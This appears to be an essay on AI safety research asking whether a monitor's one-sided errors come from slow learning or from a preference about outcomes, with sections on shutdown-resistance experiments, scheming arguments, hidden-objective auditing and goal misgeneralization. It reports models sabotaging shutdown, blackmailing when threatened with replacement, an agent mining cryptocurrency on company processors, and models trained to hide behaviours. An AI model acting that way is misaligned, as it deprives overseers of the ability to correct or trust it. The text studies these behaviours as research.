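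Questions about the past are best for distinguishing an approximation error from a preference. Bengio and colleagues require that telling the predictor which answer the system will release changes only its predictions about the future. A monitor's answer today cannot affect whether someone set a variable yesterday, so any change in the predictor's estimate is a mistake. An honest predictor may have good reason to change its predictions about the future, because the released answer can affect what happens.

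Small changes in wording can shift a network's answers for many reasons, so the experiment also needs a control, such as an irrelevant note of similar length. The network also may not treat the note as true. If its answers stay the same, it may have no preference, it may have ignored the note, or training may have given it a lean that no longer depends on how people use the answers.

### The dispute over shutdown resistance

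Whether an experiment can tell an approximation error from a preference depends heavily on which consequence investigators change, as the experiments in which models sabotaged their own shutdown show. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. Some models, most often OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even after being told to allow it.

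Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* repeated the experiment in a similar environment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
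| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The team counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, even trying to save work or submit answers early, so the 7% doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. o3 and the smaller o4-mini complied every time in the last three versions, in 500 runs of each.

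In the last version, a consequence swap, shutdown still ends the model's run but no longer prevents it from finishing its task, and the resistance disappears. The replacement warning changes what shutdown means for the model itself, and it has no effect. Together, these results suggest that the models resisted shutdown to finish the maths. Google DeepMind attributes the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and sees the risk as one of accidents. Palisade's researchers also think the models were mostly trying to complete the task.

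How reassuring this is remains in dispute. A critic who commented on Google DeepMind's post argued that resisting shutdown for the sake of a task is the worrying behaviour, because avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal. Explicit instructions can suppress the behaviour in one situation without removing the reasoning behind it. One of the investigators replied that a narrow version of this reasoning, about the task the user had set, is enough to explain the results. Training could also have produced a general tendency to resist shutdown, but this experiment is no evidence for it. In the terms used here, the resistance did depend on an outcome, which was finishing the task the user had asked for.

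The replacement test is also weaker evidence than its 100% compliance suggests. The team added the warning only to instructions that already produced full compliance, so the test could reveal only a preference strong enough to override a clear order. Adding the warning to the version with 84% compliance could have revealed a weaker preference. Gemini's output also often raised the possibility of a puzzle. In 89% of the non-compliant runs with that version, the output questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

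The result also depends on the exact wording. Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it in every model, and Google DeepMind confirmed that Palisade's versions worked less well than its own. This sensitivity is evidence against a strong, stable drive to survive, but it also means that a perfect score on one prompt is weak evidence of how a model will behave on another.

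### Changing how the network learns

If an error comes from slow learning, the kernel account predicts how fast it should shrink. Suppose the error belongs to a pattern found only among rare commands. Its eigenvalue grows roughly in proportion to the number $n$ of rare examples, so after training time $t$ the share of the error that remains is about

$$e^{-c\,n\,t},$$

where $c$ is smaller for more complex patterns. If the original training leaves half of the error, doubling either the rare examples or the training time should leave a quarter, and doubling both should leave a sixteenth. Real networks will not follow this exactly, but an error that ignores both changes is probably not due to slow learning.

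Errors with other causes respond to other changes.

| Cause of the error | More rare examples | Longer training | Larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learning | Shrinks | Shrinks | Often shrinks |
| Too little capacity | Little change | Little change | Shrinks |
| Too little evidence in the data | Shrinks | Little change | Little change |
| Training that rewards an outcome | Shrinks on actions like the new examples | May grow | May grow |

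The order in which errors disappear can also help tell the two apart. If slow learning causes the error, the server monitor's estimate for a harmful change should rise in stages as it learns single conditions, then pairs, then all three together. Investigators can check this by saving copies of the network during training. They can also compare combinations of three conditions that are equally rare but have different consequences. If the monitor learns all of them except the ones that weaken oversight, slow learning is a poor explanation.

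Changing the activation function or the loss tests a suspected cause more directly. If spectral bias is responsible, replacing ReLU units with the Hat units studied by Hong and colleagues should let the network learn the missing detail sooner from the same data. Changing the loss restored the strength of the storms GraphCast predicts. But a new loss can also change what training rewards, so investigators should choose one that does not depend on the outcome the network is suspected of preferring.

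Adding correct examples to the training data has a basic weakness as a test, because it can fix a network's errors on the cases covered regardless of their cause. A better test teaches the missing rule through examples that don't involve the suspected preference, then checks cases that do. Suppose a monitor underestimates the harm of commands that contain unset variables, and investigators suspect that it favours actions that weaken oversight. They could train it on examples in which an unset variable causes a command to delete holiday photos, then test it on commands that delete oversight records for the same reason. If the monitor had only failed to learn about unset variables, its harm estimates should improve for both kinds of command. If it favours weaker oversight, they should improve much more for the photos than for the records.

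This can also fail, because the monitor might learn a rule about photos instead of variables, just as the networks that Shah and colleagues studied used the simplest feature that worked. Investigators should therefore use several neutral settings and check that the new rule transfers between them before drawing conclusions about oversight.

Approximation errors do not always shrink steadily with more training, more data or a larger network, as GraphCast, the coloured-digit networks and Qwen3-VL showed. An error that persists with more data and a larger network deserves further tests, but its persistence is not itself evidence of a preference.

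### Retraining from other starting values

Another test is to train the same network from several sets of random starting values and compare the errors. If the errors go in different directions, the data probably did not determine the answer, so it depended on the starting values. If they go in the same direction, the cause must be something the networks share, such as the data, the architecture, the loss or a reward for some outcome, but agreement alone does not show which.

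Knowing how the networks were trained can help interpret agreement between them. If developers rewarded an outcome, every network could acquire the same preference. If they rewarded none, a preference would have to arise by accident, and the same accident in ten networks out of ten would be surprising. A learning bias, however, would produce the same distortion in all ten. So when the training is consequence-invariant, agreement favours approximation error over preference, while a distortion in only one network would give more reason to suspect a preference.

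Bengio and colleagues propose repeated training as a way to challenge their safety bound, which depends on dangerous predictors being rare among those with a similar loss. Researchers would train many predictors, group them into narrow bands by loss, and search each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would be much weaker evidence for it. If one predictor in 100 is dangerous, ten training runs have a 90% chance of producing no dangerous ones, and it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Supporting a claim that fewer than one in a million are dangerous, at the same 95% level, would take about three million runs with none found.

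They also suggest checking whether dangerous predictors in a band can be identified from information available to the training procedure, such as the size of the gradients, the remaining errors, the curvature of the loss or the optimizer's stored values. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 predictors in a band, all with about the same loss, make a harmful pattern of errors, and 5 of those 10 are among the 50 with the flattest loss. The harmful share is then 1% in the whole band but 10% in the flattest group, so training that favours flat regions could make dangerous predictors up to ten times as common within the band. $K_B$, the logarithm of the largest such increase, is therefore at least $\log 10$, or about 2.3.

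This diagnostic measures whether training could converge on dangerous predictors, not why they are dangerous. For example, among server monitors with the same loss, a large remaining error on combinations of three conditions would identify the dangerous ones almost perfectly, but they would be dangerous because they had not learned those combinations.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can test whether a network has the information it needs by training a small model, called a *probe*, to predict the correct answer from the network's internal state. The probe should do badly if the network never learned about unset variables. If the network did learn about them but distorts its answers, the probe may succeed even though the network's output is wrong.

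However, a successful probe doesn't establish a preference. The models that Vo and colleagues tested gave the usual number of legs even though their vision encoders had encoded the correct number, and the models had no apparent reason to prefer the wrong answer. A powerful probe can also compute an answer that the network never computed. Running the same probe on a network with random parameters gives some idea of how much of the result comes from the probe itself.

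Investigators can also remove an internal feature. If they remove a direction in the network's internal state that tracks whether an action weakens oversight, and the underestimates disappear, that is good evidence that the feature causes the errors. But removing a shortcut feature such as "runs with administrator rights" could have the same effect. To connect the feature with a preference, the investigators would also have to swap the rule so that a high estimate, rather than a low one, releases the action, and check whether the feature then raises the estimate.

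Reading a language model's written reasoning is easier, but it doesn't always reveal the cause of an answer. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which honesty had a downside, such as losing a raise by crediting a colleague's work. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the choices of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from its reasoning, after removing any statement of the decision. Gemini's predictions were correct about 97% of the time when Gemma went on to recommend honesty, but 53% of the time, little better than guessing, when Gemma went on to recommend deception.

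Yuan and colleagues also reworded the dilemmas, sampled new answers and added noise to the models' internal states. Each change turned deceptive answers into honest ones more often than the reverse. They conclude that deceptive answers occupy smaller, less stable regions of the models' internal state space.

Part of this difference would appear in any model that mostly recommends honesty. These models favoured the honest option about 80% of the time when they had to answer immediately. If each answer were an independent random draw with those odds, a second draw would flip 80% of deceptive answers but only 20% of honest ones. This imbalance does not affect another of Yuan and colleagues' results in the same way. When they took equal numbers of cases in which reasoning changed the answer in each direction, the models still held deceptive positions for shorter stretches than honest ones. Even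 so, fragility would be a poor way to identify a preference in a predictor, because guesses about unfamiliar cases can also be fragile.

### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers want a single number for how strongly a system pursues a goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, call a system goal-directed to the extent that its behaviour is easier to predict on the assumption that it pursues some outcome. For one decision $D$ in situation $S$, their measure is

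$$\max_{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(D\mid S)-\log\frac{1}{k}\right],$$

where $k$ is the number of options and $\pi_\beta$ describes an agent that chooses better options more often. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably it does so, and the measure uses whichever value predicts the behaviour best.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best-fitting model also predicts 80%, which gives the mouse's moves an average log-probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese scores 0.69, as does one that always moves away, which resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's result about reversed preferences. The score is zero for any outcome that the decision cannot affect.

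The measure compares a system with random choice, which is the wrong comparison for a predictor that may only lack information. If a system blocks actions with scores above 5% and uses the monitor that returns 2.9% for every action, it lets every action through. When the supposed goal is that actions run, the measure gives this system 0.69 per decision, the highest possible value, although the monitor has learned only an average.

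MacDermott and colleagues list further limits. The score depends on which outcomes the researcher thinks to measure, and it can change when the system meets different situations. Calculating it requires running other policies in the same environment, so past records are not enough. They suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues, which swap the consequences of actions, might separate true goals from spurious ones.

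Later proposals have not removed the difficulty. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses classifiers to distinguish policies that are optimal for some reward from policies picked at random. Telling them apart was harder in environments with little structure. When the researchers drew 10,000 random rewards in environments with random transitions, even the most common optimal policy appeared only one to three times, so the optimal policies were spread out much like random ones.

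Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, grade agency in a toy maze by *empowerment*, which is how much information a system's actions can carry to its expected observations. They produce versions with no, intermediate and high agency by changing the system's internal model. Empowerment measures how much influence a system has, regardless of how the system uses it. A monitor whose verdict alone decides whether an action runs can have one bit of influence per decision without preferring any result.

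### Can the methods find a planted preference?

A test's failure to find a preference is weak evidence unless the test can detect a preference known to exist. Researchers therefore plant hidden objectives in models and ask others to find them. In a 2025 study by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its reward.

That result comes from a single model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is to subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from invented documents that described it. All were then trained not to admit it.

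An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Steering the internal state toward honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper model that tries many openings for the model's answer | 51.6% |
| A helper model that tries many passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |

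Tools that examine a model's internal state raised the investigator's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training, the tools made the investigator slightly less successful. The hardest models had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. The investigator succeeded on these 22.2% of the time on average, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation with them by more than 2.1 percentage points.

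The model that flatters Anthropic's researchers shows why investigators must vary the right circumstance. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed the flattery. A tool that made the models write the user's side of a conversation produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the models treated staff of different companies and succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. A consequence swap will likewise miss a preference for any outcome that nobody thinks to vary.

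These studies are less informative about how often the investigator would find a preference in a model without one, because every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour. The honesty-steering result suggests that such false positives are a risk, since steered models often reported faults they did not have, and this led the investigator to follow false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues also point out that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow training tends to leave recognisable traces in a network.

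To test whether a method can tell an approximation error from a preference, researchers would also need models with deliberately created gaps in their knowledge. They could remove every command with an unset variable from one monitor's training data, reward another monitor for releasing actions that weaken oversight, and adjust both until they made similar errors. A method that attributed both monitors' errors to a preference would fail the test, however many hidden objectives it had found.

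### How many cases does a test need?

Rare cases make errors hard to measure against real outcomes. For a group of $n$ actions of which a share $p$ do harm, the observed log-odds of harm have a standard error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}}.$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 between the errors in two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, investigators need about 63 harmful outcomes in each group. That takes about 6,300 actions per group if 1% of the actions do harm, and about 63,000 if 0.1% do.

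A consequence swap needs far fewer commands because it compares two answers to the same question and does not require any harm to occur. If the difference between the answers has a standard deviation of 1 across commands, 32 commands give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.5. Detecting a shift of 0.1 with the same probability would take about 800.

However, the commands must differ in more than wording. Ten wordings of each of the 32 commands would make 320 questions, but if the results for different wordings of a command have a correlation of 0.9, the questions carry only about as much information as 35 separate commands. Also, if investigators test for 20 different preferences at the 5% level in a network that has none, they should expect about one false alarm. They can guard against this by repeating any positive test on new commands.

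## Could a bias toward simplicity itself produce a goal?

Simplicity bias could lead a network to pursue a goal if doing so is a simpler rule than the one developers intended and both rules fit the training data. In that case, a learning bias and a preference could both help explain the network's one-sided errors.

### When a search is shorter than a list of answers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) examines when training would produce a mesa-optimizer, a network that is itself an optimizer. A mesa-optimizer searches through possible outputs or plans for one that scores well on an objective represented inside it. Most networks are not optimizers in this sense. For example, training optimizes an image classifier to make few errors, but the classifier does not generally search for anything when it labels a photograph.

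The argument for expecting such networks is about compression. Some tasks require very complex behaviour, but training tends to produce simpler algorithms, so training should favour a policy that uses the general structure of the task over one that stores the correct output for every input. Suppose an agent must solve 1,000 mazes, each in 50 moves. Storing every move at two bits each takes 100,000 bits, while a procedure that searches any maze for a route to a given target might take 5,000.

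The target only has to fit the training data. If every maze has a piece of cheese in its upper right corner, "reach the corner" and "reach the cheese" produce the same moves. A forum comment, *Does it need to be either "pure search" or "no search"?*, adds that the short description covers the whole optimizer, not just its goal. The goal may therefore not look simple to a person.

A short program can need many parameters, however. Each layer of an ordinary network has its own weights, so a search that repeats one step 20 times in a single pass needs 20 copies of that step. This is less of a problem for language models that write out their reasoning, because they reuse all their weights for each new token. The forum post *Inner search processes are not compute efficient* also disputes the argument, on the grounds that inner search uses computation inefficiently.

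An internal search can also be about something other than outcomes in the world. A command monitor might search through the possible settings of a variable for the one that best explains the evidence, and its estimate would be the same whatever people did with that estimate. So the compression argument supports internal search better than it supports a preference about outcomes.

### Are simple goals easier to find than intended ones?

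Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines a more specific worry, that a bias toward simplicity could favor *schemers*, AIs that perform well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. Almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or staples, could motivate this strategy. Training could therefore produce a schemer with whichever of these goals is simplest, whereas an AI that values the task itself needs one particular goal, which may be complicated.

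Carlsmith accepts this reasoning but thinks the advantage is small. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, so leaving one out saves at most a millionth of the model. Even this overstates the saving, because a schemer must also understand what its training rewards, so it can save only on specifying which concept is its goal. If the model has $2^{50}$ concepts, picking one out takes at most 50 bits on average. At one parameter per bit, that is a twenty-billionth of the model.

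Scheming also requires extra computation, since the model has to work out that doing well in training serves its goal. If this takes 10 of the 10,000 steps available for each input, it uses 0.1% of the model's computation, which is a thousand times the one-millionth share of parameters saved. Carlsmith calls this a toy calculation, and shares of parameters and computation are not directly comparable. But it shows that a simple goal can require a more complicated algorithm to pursue it.

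The simplicity argument is weaker still for predictors. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) concludes that, in a model that already understands the world well, simplicity favours deception only if the intended goal is much more complex than the simplest long-term goal. Accurate prediction may be too simple a goal to meet that condition.

### Counting arguments and their critics

Carlsmith gives more weight to a related counting argument, which holds that many more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good performance, so we might expect training to produce one of the goals that lead to scheming. He rejects the strict version, which treats every possible model as equally likely, because training could favour one kind of model over another. He keeps a "hazy" version, which says that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial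 weight. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for models that already pursue goals and understand that they are in training.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalize. In one experiment they cite, a network learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those 992 gives arbitrary answers to the rest, and one picked at random would be right on about one new problem in 20,000. But the network did generalize. Networks can also learn solutions that generalize badly. In a separate classification task, researchers deliberately trained networks that fit the training data almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new data, whereas ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5%.

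Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every possibility when there is no known reason to favour one. The probabilities it gives depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. If every orientation of a die were equally likely, dice would often come to rest on a corner. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but unlike Carlsmith's figure, theirs does not assume that the model already has goals.

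They also cite spectral bias as evidence against scheming, since a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it is no longer being tested. Similarly, a monitor that distorted its estimates only for commands that weaken oversight would have to treat nearly identical inputs differently, which networks learn to do late. The same bias that makes a monitor miss a rare, complex harm would therefore also make it hard for the monitor to learn a preference aimed precisely at that harm. This difficulty would not apply to a cruder preference, such as a lean toward low estimates everywhere, or to a precise one if the network's internal features already widely separated commands that weaken oversight from those that don't.

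### The disagreement is about what to count

Commenters on the essay object that the addition example should count parameter settings instead of functions. Training adjusts parameters, and a simple function usually corresponds to more parameter settings than a complex one does. If we count settings, the argument no longer implies that networks will fail to generalize.

Suppose a network has 20 parameters that can each be 0 or 1, which gives about a million settings. The intended rule fixes 5 of them and leaves 15 free, so 32,768 settings implement it. There are also 1,000 unintended rules that fit the training data. If each unintended rule fixes 12 parameters, only 256 settings implement it, but together the unintended rules have 256,000, nearly eight times as many as the intended one. If each fixes 16, together they have 16,000, about half as many as the intended one. The unintended rules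 outnumber the intended one by 1,000 to 1 in both cases.

So the answer depends on how many unintended goals there are and how much of the network each takes up. Nobody in this dispute has measured either for goals in a large network. Mingard and colleagues found that the two effects nearly cancel for Boolean functions in random networks, but Boolean functions are very different from long-term goals. Even a correct count of settings might not predict the outcome, because gradient descent has to build a network step by step. Carlsmith guesses that the path matters, and that scheming is more likely if it does.

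Bengio and colleagues also make a counting argument when they claim that predictors coordinated toward harm are sparse, but they reach the opposite conclusion from the argument for scheming. Their theorem counts randomly initialized networks, not functions. However, the intuition that harmful patterns are a tiny minority of all possible errors has the same weakness as the argument for scheming, because a small number of patterns can have a large share of the probability.

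Bengio and colleagues also apply the argument to hidden optimizers. Such an optimizer would have to either show up in the explanations the system generates or produce a coherent pattern of wrong answers. They expect such a pattern to be rare and to raise the loss. A simple goal weakens the claim that such patterns are rare, just as a single mislearned rule does.

Their other claim, that training gives such predictors no signal, is harder to dismiss. "Give the best estimate" is a shorter rule than "give the best estimate unless a lower one would let the action run", and the longer rule loses accuracy wherever the training data cover the exception. But a shortcut is usually shorter than the rule it replaces. For a network trained only to fit data, simplicity bias therefore makes ignorance more likely and an added preference less likely. The remaining possibility is a schemer whose goal replaces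 the aim of accuracy, but that goal would be simpler by at most the small amount Carlsmith calculated.

### Agents that learned to go to the end of the level

Experiments on *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent remains capable in new conditions but pursues a goal its developers didn't intend, show which goals an agent learns when several earn the same reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

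An agent that runs to the right sometimes hits the coin by accident, so its success rate should be compared with a baseline. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and the 3.63-percentage-point difference could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

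When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. These results count against the strict counting argument, since a vast number of strange rules also fit the varied levels. Agents needed more variety in mazes. Those trained with cheese in the upper right corner kept heading there until the region where it could appear was quite large.

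Other tests separated cues that had always occurred together. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned colour rather than shape. In another game, opening chests earned the reward and each chest needed a key. When keys became plentiful, an agent trained where they were scarce kept collecting keys it could not use.

Simplicity may not explain these choices. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a substitute goal may use simpler features, but that it may also give more frequent feedback, as keys do compared with chests. A single training run can also produce two substitute goals. In CoinRun, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values next to the end wall, but the part that chooses actions had learned to move right. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent went through it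 all 114 times.

Running to the right does not require an internal search either. The agents may have had only a habit that looks like a goal, and Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

### From agents to predictors

These results come from agents trained by reward because only such training scores a network on the consequences of its actions. The agent's moves determined whether it reached the coin, so any rule that led it there earned the same reward, including rules about places. A predictor trained on fixed records cannot affect its score this way, because its answer about one command does not change the next example or the recorded outcome.

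In a predictor, the same weakness produces a different error. A monitor that looks only for administrator rights has taken a shortcut, as the agent did by going right. Its estimates will be wrong when that cue fails, but they will not depend on their own effects. The coin experiments are therefore good evidence that training can select an easy substitute, but not that a pure predictor's substitute will be a preference about outcomes.

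Predicting human text is a less clear case. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* uses the term "implicit agency" for goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified, and traces it to two stages of training. Language models first learn to imitate text by people who have goals, including staying alive. Reinforcement learning then strengthens this behaviour by rewarding the models for acting coherently to achieve results.

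Imitation alone could produce an outcome-directed distortion. Suppose a model continues a report by a salesperson who plays down a product's risks. An accurate continuation would give a low risk estimate, or a higher one if the salesperson stood to gain from it. The model has fitted its data correctly, but anyone who reads its output as an estimate of the actual risk gets a distorted answer. This is why Scientist AI would record most text as claims by particular sources.

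The incidents that LawZero describes do not show that a bias toward simplicity produced the unwanted behaviour, because none of them compared simple goals with complex ones. In a December 2025 preprint, researchers at Alibaba reported that one of their agents had opened a connection to an outside address and used company processors to mine cryptocurrency. In an Anthropic experiment, models from several companies used blackmail when threatened with shutdown. LawZero acknowledges that such studies do not necessarily identify the behaviour's source, and that Claude stopped blackmailing when told to put ethical principles first. The shutdown resistance that Palisade Research found also seemed to come from unfinished tasks rather than an imitated wish to survive.

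### Which predictors deserve suspicion beforehand?

LawZero is developing Scientist AI, so it has a stake in blaming imitation and reward. But the distinction is based on what each kind of training scores, so it holds even without the incidents. It suggests the following order in which to suspect possible sources of error, before anyone examines a predictor's errors.

| What training scores | Likely substitute for the intended rule | Initial suspicion of a preference |
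|---|---|---|
| Agreement with recorded outcomes | A shortcut or the base rate | Low |
| Agreement with human text | What a person with a stake would write | Moderate |
| Approval by users or raters | Whatever pleases them | High |
| The results of acting on the answers | Whatever brings about the rewarded result | Highest |

A monitor built from an existing language model may belong in several rows, even if its final training used only recorded outcomes.

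Developers can also introduce a reward without noticing when they choose among trained networks. Suppose a company trains 20 monitors on fixed records and keeps the one that draws the fewest complaints about blocked actions. This selection rewards low estimates even though no training run did. Choosing one of 20 monitors supplies at most 4.3 bits of information, which is far too little to build a complex goal but enough to pick out a monitor that already tends to let actions run.
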